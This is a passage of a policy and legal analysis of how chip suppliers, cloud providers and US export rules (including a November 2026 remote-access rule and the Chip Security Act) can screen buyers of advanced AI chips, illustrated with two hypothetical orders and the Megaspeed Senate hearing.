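Even the exact total of computation is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or running the model with far more computation. So a cloud provider can tell a regulator which customers deserve attention, but not whether their models are safe.

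### Order A and the limits of a chip designer's knowledge

Suppose the American developer in Order A gets its 50,000 chips from Nvidia. The Taiwanese server maker is the direct customer, but Nvidia would almost certainly notice an order this large, and its engineers may well have helped plan the site. Nvidia would probably know the developer's name, the site's address, the number of chips and roughly when they would start running.

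None of this reveals how safely the developer trains its models. To judge that, Nvidia would need to know what data the model was trained on, whether the finished model can help someone make a weapon, whether it tries to deceive its testers, how well the developer protects it from theft, and what the developer does when a test goes badly. A careful developer and a reckless one could order the same chips for identical buildings, and Nvidia could not tell them apart even if it had 100% of the market.

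It also has little means of acting in time, because the developer owns the servers once they are in Texas. Nvidia could threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, and a developer trying to keep up with its rivals would take that seriously. The threat might influence the developer's general conduct over a year or two, but it could not interrupt a dangerous run. At 40% utilisation, Order A's chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about six days.

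Kraakman's conditions point towards regulating this developer directly. It is an American company with a known address and extensive property in Texas, so the government can inspect it, fine it or order it to stop. Direct penalties might still fail if an accident did more damage than the company could pay for, since it can't lose more than it owns. That is a good argument for checking models before an accident, but it does not make Nvidia the right company to check them.

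Supporters of supplier duties could answer that Nvidia need not judge safety itself. It could ask for a certificate from a regulator or auditor who has seen the tests, as a pharmacist asks for a prescription without examining the patient. This would solve the problem of knowledge, and it is the main idea behind safety conditions on sale. But it requires a competent body to issue the certificates, and once that body exists, Nvidia's only contribution is the threat to withhold supply.

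Order B fits the gatekeeper model much better, at least for keeping chips out of China. The buyer is a year-old Malaysian company that American authorities may struggle to punish, and it could disappear before they tried. The seller earns money from the sale wherever the chips end up. Checks on the company's owners, premises and funding could expose a front company before the chips leave, at a modest cost for an order worth well over $100 million. The weak point is reliability, because an order of 5,000 chips is small enough for the buyer to try another supplier. The duty would therefore have to cover all suppliers, as similar duties do for banks and drug distributors. Even then, a check at the time of sale would reveal little about who will rent the computing power, since the company has not yet signed up most of its customers.

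### The rival proposal: screening by cloud providers

Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 that cloud providers should do the screening instead. US export controls at the time restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips online. Egan and Heim thought a complete ban on such rentals would harm American cloud companies and push China to develop its own supply. They also argued that cloud access is easier to control than chips. A provider can limit a customer's use or cut it off at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it.

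Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold for total computation and revise it regularly. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate the number of operations from their billing records. They would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, watch for fraud and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Smaller customers would notice little difference. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run the scheme and other countries to join it.

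Heim and colleagues developed the idea in March 2024, proposing that cloud providers secure the models on their machines, keep records of use, verify what customers told the government, and cut off those who broke the rules. They compared these duties to those of airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in certain cases. They also saw that a company training models in its own data centre could escape the rules by saying that it had no customers, so they wanted internal use to be treated like any other. Without such a provision, a scheme for cloud providers would not cover Order A.

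Their proposal was meant to complement rules for AI developers. Both papers would apply the screening duty to any cloud provider with enough computing power for the largest training runs, whether or not it is dominant.

#### The 2024 draft rule

The US government drafted a rule of this kind but did not adopt it. Acting under executive orders of January 2021 and October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed the rule on 29 January 2024 for American companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, these companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that someone could use for cyberattacks. They would also have had to look for the real owners of any customer that was a company, which according to the National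 Law Review meant anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.

The draft targeted foreign customers, so the developer in Order A would have faced no such checks even if it had rented its chips instead of buying them. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers whose use reached the level of the most advanced AI.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the draft's scope made little sense and that it ignored how much customer information cloud providers can get. A provider that sells through a reseller may know only the reseller, and chip designers have much the same difficulty.

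The draft has made no visible progress since its consultation closed on 29 April 2024, some months before President Trump revoked the October 2023 order. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology rules, gives the draft's status as "processing consultation" and lists no later step. The October 2023 order only told the Commerce Department to propose the identity checks, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them as something the order required. No cloud company has had to carry them out under this rule.

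#### California's cluster clause

California came closer to passing a law. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, mainly covered developers of very large models, but one clause applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. If a customer wanted enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records and be able to shut down the customer's use promptly.

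The clause applied according to a cluster's size, regardless of market share. On the assumptions used so far, Order A's 50,000 chips would have half the required capacity, while 50,000 B200s would exceed it. Even above the threshold, the clause would have had little effect on the developer in Order A, because it has no outside customers. The bill covered such companies through its separate duties on developers, which is where Kraakman's conditions would put them.

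Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A narrower California law, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits the vetoed bill's clause on computing clusters.

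#### Where cloud screening stands in late 2026

Cloud screening returned in November 2026 as an export control. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires overseas data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any Chinese ownership. An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use. If the Malaysian provider in Order B signed up a large Chinese customer a year after delivery, it would need its own licence.

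This is a sensible division of labour, because each company has to find out about the customers it deals with. As with banks, the duty depends on a company's position in the supply chain, whatever its market share. However, the rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, and it does not address whether anyone, Chinese or American, trains models safely.

Congress has considered going further. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act by February 2026, which Tang and Tran say would clearly extend export-control powers to cloud services. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would help providers that want to report a customer but worry about the legal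 consequences. However, Kraakman's case for a gatekeeper duty rests largely on companies that would rather keep the customer, and the bill would not require them to report.

Cloud screening raises problems that chip screening mostly avoids, because a cloud provider handles its customers' data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. It also casts doubt on whether automated monitoring of customers' activity would be legally and commercially workable on the scale required. Heim and colleagues had tried to avoid these problems by relying on billing data and basic technical records.

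That works less well when customers split their work between providers. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted said that if a developer could spread a run over about ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to check many more ordinary companies and researchers, and compare accounts to see which belonged together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform for cloud providers to share information, much like the clearinghouse that the drug distributors had to set up.

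## Customer screening under US export law

American exporters have had to look into their customers for decades under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which now also cover AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR forbid certain sales without a licence, and several of these bans apply only if the seller knew where the goods were going or what the buyer would do with them. There is no general requirement to identify every buyer, so companies screen customers mainly to find out whether they need a licence. A mistake can lead to a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be well over $200 million for Order B, the Malaysian cloud provider's 5,000 chips.

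BIS also claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere in the world with American technology, so a reseller in Singapore that sells Nvidia servers to a Malaysian buyer has to follow the same rules as Nvidia. Each company in the supply chain is responsible for what it knows itself.

### Knowledge, red flags and self-blinding

Under BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's list of definitions, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is sure of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer this awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. American anti-bribery law has had a similar test since 1988, which helps prosecutors reach companies that pay bribes through agents. BIS brought the test into the EAR in 1996. It also suits chips, which often reach forbidden users through middlemen.

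The words "future occurrence" matter for Order B because the provider has not yet signed up most of its customers. If the provider's investors, sales staff and first letters of interest all came from China, the seller would probably still be aware of a high probability that Chinese companies would rent the chips.

A red flag is a fact suggesting that a sale may break the rules. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives examples, such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss what the goods are for, has little business history, offers cash for an expensive item, or turns down routine installation and maintenance. Under this guidance, a seller that sees no red flags can generally rely on what the buyer has told it without verifying it. If it does see one, it has to make enquiries. If these don't produce a satisfactory explanation, it should give up the sale or take what it knows to BIS, for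 instance by applying for a licence.

A company that never hears anything suspicious never has to ask questions, which could encourage companies to avoid information. BIS therefore warns them not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. If a sales manager tells staff to avoid finding out who the final user is, for example, BIS may treat that instruction as evidence of knowledge. BIS applies the same principle to banks that finance exports. The law firm MassPoint notes that BIS expects a bank to know less than an exporter about the goods, but does not let the bank accept a customer's assurances when it has reason to know they are false.

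BIS (2004) once proposed to define knowledge partly by what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would have concluded, and to protect companies from liability if they followed a set procedure. The proposal would also have deleted a sentence in the customer guidance stating that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". Both that sentence and the older definition of knowledge remain. An honest but incompetent exporter can therefore miss a warning sign that its competitors would have caught and still not have "knowledge", although a company with a large compliance department would find this hard to argue.

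### A compliant check of Order B

Suppose a reseller in Singapore received Order B in early November 2026, when a sale to Malaysia did not yet need a licence because of its destination alone.

The easiest step is to check names against the government's lists of restricted parties, which the Commerce, State and Treasury departments combine into one searchable list. The reseller would look up the provider, its directors, its owners and the freight company. Some matches do not rule out doing business, but BIS (2024) recommended that banks give even those heavy weight. A year-old company will usually pass because the government has not had time to list it.

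Next, the reseller has to trace the provider's ownership to its ultimate parent company. Suppose a Singapore holding company owns 70% of the provider, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The provider's ultimate parent is then in China, and the sale needs a licence even though the buyer and its data centre are in Malaysia. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owned the 70% instead, there would be no Chinese parent company and the ultimate-parent test would not apply, but the reseller would still have a reason to ask where the money came from. Another warning sign is a provider founded after October 2022, when the first US controls on AI chips began. BIS advised chip exporters in May 2025 to check for this.

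The third question is what the provider will do with the chips. The reseller could ask for a business plan, a list of expected tenants and a signed statement of end use. It is normal for a new cloud provider to buy some chips before it has tenants, but it would be odd for one to buy 5,000 without being able to name a likely customer or explain how it will repay its lenders.

The site is easier to verify. Order B's chips need a little over 6 megawatts before cooling, so the reseller can ask for the lease and the electricity contract. If the building had a 2-megawatt connection, it could run about 1,600 of the chips at most, and the reseller would have to find out where the other 3,400 were going.

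Finally, the reseller must consider whether the provider will sell the servers on. A buyer that plans to run expensive machines for years normally wants a warranty, spare parts and help with installation, so one that wants none of these, or asks for delivery to a freight warehouse, may be planning to move the goods elsewhere. A contract can ban resale and allow later inspections, but the inspections help only if someone carries them out.

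The reseller can ship the chips and keep its records if the answers are consistent, but it has to stop if a red flag remains. Nvidia, further up the supply chain, may never see the lease or the business plan. But it would have its own duty to ask questions if its engineers visited the site and found it half empty.

### From destination to ultimate parent

Under the US export rules of October 2022, whether an advanced AI chip needed a licence depended mainly on where it was going. Chips going to China needed one, but a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and, in most cases, buy the same chips there without one.

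BIS closed this gap a year later with rules that, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023), included new measures against circumvention. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that the rule on chips kept the requirement for China as a whole and took effect on 17 November 2023. It also added a headquarters test. A sale anywhere in the world now needed a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. (The EAR call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, and they include China, Russia and Iran.)

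The Biden administration tried to go much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, BIS issued guidance on spotting diversion, including the point about a customer's founding date. BIS also warned that exporters might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew it would train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of companies from the embargoed countries.

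According to Morrison Foerster, exporters were then unsure which parts of the abandoned rule still applied, because some parts had only restated earlier guidance. BIS issued further guidance on foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. By November, BIS was describing the headquarters test as existing law. Under that test, a subsidiary needed a licence if its ultimate parent was in an embargoed country or Macau.

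A seller that makes an honest mistake is more exposed to penalties under the headquarters test than under a ban that depends on knowledge. Where a parent company has its headquarters doesn't depend on what the seller knows, and a federal appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving knowledge. A seller that overlooks the Shenzhen parent could therefore be fined even if the provider forged its ownership records, though BIS would probably be more lenient in that case.

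### Why renting a chip was not an export

The headquarters test still let a Chinese company rent chips that it could not buy. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that an export means sending something abroad or handing it over. A tenant in Shanghai who runs a program on a server in Malaysia receives the results, but the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS took a similar view of software that a foreign user could run on an American server without downloading it.

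This made sense in 2009, when few people thought of rented computing as a substitute for owning a strategic chip. By 2024, however, a Chinese developer could legally rent thousands of H100s abroad, even with the chip seller's knowledge, as long as it did not violate the separate bans on weapons and military uses. A reseller that checked Order B perfectly would therefore have recorded that the tenants were Chinese and shipped the order.

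### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued its remote access rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

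The main provision, the new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence for chips that will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It applies to data centres anywhere abroad. Because it uses the headquarters test for their tenants, it also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and tenants from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider each application on its merits.

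#### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's power in export law. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and a data centre could provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold. Nvidia's B200 provides about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the limit is around 300 B200s, or a little more than four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

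If Order B consisted of H100s, its total would be about 79 million TPP, 6.6 times the threshold. The provider would need a licence once Chinese tenants had access to more than about 15% of its chips.

The threshold is low compared with those in AI safety proposals. At 40% utilisation, a tenant using 757 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations. California's vetoed bill would have applied only to clusters with more than 100 times this capacity. Still, 757 chips are plenty for running existing models or for research on smaller ones. The rule also limits only how much capacity a tenant has at once, not how long the tenant can keep it.

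A provider cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose the Malaysian provider gave Chinese tenants 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another. Neither site would reach the threshold, but together they would have about 12.7 million TPP, and the provider would need a licence if the sites were linked. The firm advises operators to consider keeping the computing they sell to customers from the restricted countries separate from their other computing, and to comment on how BIS should calculate the total for linked sites.

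#### Later changes, old contracts and one exception

A data centre's owner or operator needs its own licence if large Chinese tenants arrive after the chips do, even if it had no part in the original sale. The EAR already treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, and the new rule counts Chinese tenants above the threshold as a new end use. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule formally preserves BIS's older view that renting is not an export, but narrows it considerably.

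Data centres that already had such tenants have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier deals were legal.

A company also cannot avoid export controls by building the chip into another product. US export law normally exempts foreign goods that contain only a small amount of American content, but this exemption does not apply if someone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use.

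The rule makes one exception based on how the chips are used. Tenants may use them without a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS thinks these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. A chip seller has no good way to check what tenants use the chips for, and even a cloud provider might struggle, since a company can train a recommender and a chatbot on the same machines.

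#### The five added countries

A second licence requirement now covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security staff. BIS also says it may penalise governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

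Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the seller reports the transaction. The rule on Chinese tenants still applies to them.

The table shows how the triggers have changed. It assumes that nobody involved is on a restricted-party list and that the seller knows of no military use. "Chinese tenants" means Chinese companies with access to more than 12,000,000 TPP.

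| Buyer and use of the chips | October 2022 | November 2023 | 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, data centre in China | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company, data centre in Malaysia | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, with Chinese tenants | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, without Chinese tenants | No licence | No licence | Licence |
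| American company in Malaysia, with Chinese tenants | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| American company in Malaysia, without Chinese tenants | No licence | No licence | No licence, but the seller reports the sale |

Order B therefore needs a licence today unless the provider has an American parent company and no Chinese tenants above the threshold. If a licence is needed, BIS now decides whether to grant it, but the reseller still has to do its check because the government will want the answers.

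The rule also restricts chip factories, or foundries. Under an earlier rule, a foundry had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip until someone showed otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome this presumption for designers from certain countries. Usually, a seller may assume that a sale is lawful until it sees a red flag. The new rule's standard for chip exporters falls between these two, because BIS expects "robust due diligence" from them, apparently even when there is no red flag.

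### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows how hard it can be to say what a supplier knew. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had separated from a Chinese games company in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. US officials have been investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

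Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and has since returned, testified about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he had learned of the US investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

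Senators of both parties thought Nvidia should have known more and acted sooner. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listing smuggling, middlemen in other countries and remote access as methods of evasion. He asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology without permanent oversight. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security for years and of misleading the public about it.

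Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips or would do so. He also said Nvidia had a global team to vet sales, had created two senior compliance posts and had released software to help locate its chips, and he argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after server makers had bought the chips. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were not Nvidia's customers and that knowing them was "a real problem".

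Huang's denial is about belief, which is narrower than knowledge under the EAR. A supplier may be aware of a high probability that a customer is diverting chips without believing that it is. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she could not tell whether Nvidia's ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Under export law, deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge, while failing to notice them generally does not. The standard that BIS proposed in 2004 would have made failing to notice a much weaker excuse.

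When Nvidia was supplying Megaspeed, US export rules let a seller rely on the buyer's word if there were no red flags. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, argues that the law already required Nvidia to question its customers, check their answers and refuse suspicious sales. This is right once a red flag appears, but too strong as a general statement, and it fits the rule of November 2026 better than the earlier rules.

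Nvidia did have red flags, though, including a government investigation and Megaspeed's reluctance to show its chips. Once it knew of them, Nvidia had to make enquiries before selling Megaspeed anything more. The most important open question is what Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, directly or through server makers, between learning of that reluctance and June 2025. If it sold nothing, the system worked, though slowly. If it kept selling without a good explanation for the missing inspections, a prosecutor could argue that it consciously disregarded what it knew.

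Other facts are unsettled too. Huang said Nvidia was still learning from press reports about affiliates Megaspeed may have worked with. Legality also depends on what happened to the chips. If Megaspeed moved servers to China, someone broke the law. If it kept them in its own data centres and rented them to Chinese companies for civilian work, that was probably legal under BIS's old opinions, even though the Chinese companies would have got much the same computing power. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

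### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

According to Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or about 18%, of the company's $130.5 billion revenue. Shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of goods billed there must have gone elsewhere.

A difference between the billing and delivery addresses is a poor test of whether an order is suspicious. In early 2025, many people were suspicious of Nvidia's sales that were billed to Singapore but delivered elsewhere. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is common among multinational companies. The suspicions and Nvidia's explanation could both be partly right. But if Nvidia had stopped every such order, it would have held up about a sixth of its sales, most of which may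 well have been legitimate.

The delivery address is more useful, though it may only be the chip's first stop. If Nvidia ships a chip to a server factory in Taiwan, its delivery record shows Taiwan wherever the finished server goes. Neither address is enough to apply the headquarters test. An American cloud company and a Chinese one could both have a purchasing office in Singapore and receive goods at the same factory, but only the Chinese company's order would need a licence under that test.

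The distinction between billing and shipping now also matters because Singapore is one of the five added countries. A server shipped to Singapore needs a licence unless the buyer is American, but one that a customer pays for in Singapore and installs in Japan does not need one on that ground. A supplier that relies only on its invoices could therefore overlook this requirement or apply it where it does not hold.

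### Who and where, but not how safely

All these checks concern who gets the chips and where they go. Even the rule on Chinese tenants, which comes closest to regulating use, mostly depends on where a company has its headquarters. If a Dutch developer rented all 5,000 of Order B's chips for two months at 40% utilisation, it could perform just over 10^25 operations, enough for the EU to presume that the resulting model poses systemic risk. Section 744.24 would not apply to that run, but a Shanghai developer could not start the same run until someone had obtained a licence, however carefully it tested its models.

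BIS does share some of AI safety researchers' concerns. It wrote that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the Dutch developer's model might have the same abilities. The customer records would still be useful to a safety regulator, who would first need to know who had the chips, how many they had and where.

The supplier would have fewer records for Order A, the American developer's 50,000 chips. The chips are going to an American company in Texas, so the supplier has no export licence to apply for and no foreign parent to trace. A careful supplier would still check the developer against the restricted-party lists, but if it found no match, it would have nothing more to ask.

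## Reporting duties and chip location checks

Exporters keep most of what they learn about their customers in their own files until they apply for a licence or an investigator asks for it. A reporting duty would require them to routinely send the government some of their information about sales, chip locations, suspected diversion or very large clusters.

### What a safety regulator could learn

Sales reports would be the cheapest option, since every company already keeps invoices. A regulator could use them to estimate the most computing power each buyer might have, but only if every supplier reported. Suppose the American developer in Order A bought 25,000 accelerators from Nvidia and 25,000 from Google. Each company's report would show only half of the 50,000 chips, so the regulator would have to add the two together. Sales figures also go out of date as soon as a buyer resells chips.

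A regulator could use location reports to check that the chips were still where the buyer said they would be. This matters for safety mainly because inspectors need an address. Many chips at one address also suggest a large cluster, although the chips might belong to several unconnected tenants.

Suspected diversion is the most urgent of the four. If governments ever limited the size of training runs, they would find the limit hardest to enforce on chips that had disappeared from their declared sites. Still, a report that 5,000 chips had gone missing would not show whether anyone was training a dangerous model with them.

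Cluster reports would be the most useful for safety because they could arrive before the training run. A large data centre takes many months to build and fill, so a regulator that heard about Order A when the developer signed its lease could ask about safety testing before training began. Nvidia might know about the site, but the developer would know more, including how many chips it had bought from other suppliers.

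### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Chip location is the only one of these four that suppliers need new technology to report. Satellite positioning works poorly inside large buildings and is easy to fake, so most proposals rely on latency, the time a signal takes to travel.

A server at a known position, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that never leaves the chip, and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply and reuse it from somewhere else.

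A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the whole round trip takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms going each way, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds a delay. Both can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. Radio signals and satellite laser links travel at about 300 km per ms, so a regulator who suspected a buyer of using them would have to allow for 1,500 km.

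Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and Order B's chips are in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. A 10 ms reply would rule out Hainan, the nearest province of China, even with the wider limit, because Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. It would not rule out Jakarta, about 900 km away. Several landmarks in different places would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

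Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of these location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, or about a third of a millisecond on the round trip, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data centre in Johor from one in Singapore, or one building from its neighbour.

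Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip, what the chip is computing, or whether it is connected to the thousands of others nearby. If a Shanghai company rented Order B's entire cluster, the check would still correctly place every chip in Johor, so it is little help in enforcing the November 2026 rule on Chinese tenants.

The check also depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could have another machine in Johor answer while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. Disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier, but then the landmark gets no reply, and the law has to specify what a company must do when a chip doesn't respond.

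### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led its introduction in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The bill has changed since then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) sets out each clause of an August 2025 draft. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later text in March 2026, and Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its main provisions.

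#### Location checks

Under the March text, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". These checks need less precision than tracking each chip to a building, and latency measurements are accurate enough for them in most of the world.

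Commerce could accept regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site, timed replies to a landmark, or another method it trusted, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. The August draft would also accept certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips. Rehman notes that any one of these would be enough. The bill, which many people describe as chip tracking, could therefore take effect mostly through inspections and paperwork.

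Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the inspection clause, because a company that knows the date can prepare. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason, Rehman says. Order B would fill about 70 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which would be hard to hide at short notice. But a provider that had already sent its chips away could borrow others for a scheduled visit, unless inspectors checked serial numbers.

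#### Notice of diversion or tampering

Under the August 2025 draft, a licence holder would have to report promptly only if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March text is much stricter. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report whenever the mechanism failed, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been diverted.

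This change covers chips that stop responding. If Order B's provider disconnected its chips from the internet, the supplier would have no credible information that they had moved and no confirmation that they had stayed. The change would also cause many false alarms. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to respond on a given day because of maintenance or a broken connection, there would be 1,000 cases to resolve, so the time allowed for repairs matters.

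#### Further mechanisms

Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms. The August 2025 draft requires the study to cover, among other things, ways to prevent tampering, the effect on a chip's performance, the risk of new security flaws, and the cost of defeating the mechanism on a large scale. The cost estimate would be especially valuable because a check that costs $50 to defeat would be almost useless on a $37,000 chip.

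In the March text, the study is due two years after enactment, and Commerce then has two more years in which it "may" require the improvements, where an earlier version said "shall". If the bill became law this month, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030, by which time Nvidia would probably have replaced its designs three or four times. Rehman thinks these deadlines are far too late and blames industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association.

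#### Kill switches, factories and records

A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The August draft provides that nothing in it requires Commerce to demand mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban because it leaves open whether Commerce could choose to demand them. The draft also exempts companies that only manufacture chips, so the duties would not apply to TSMC.

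The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user. This may be the most important clause for AI safety, because such a record would be close to the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed. A bracketed note in the August draft shows that the record's contents were still undecided. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because governments could later use it to verify a treaty on AI. Even a compulsory record would omit Order A, since the bill covers only chips that go abroad.

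#### From committee to defence bill

The House committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had made the effort more urgent.

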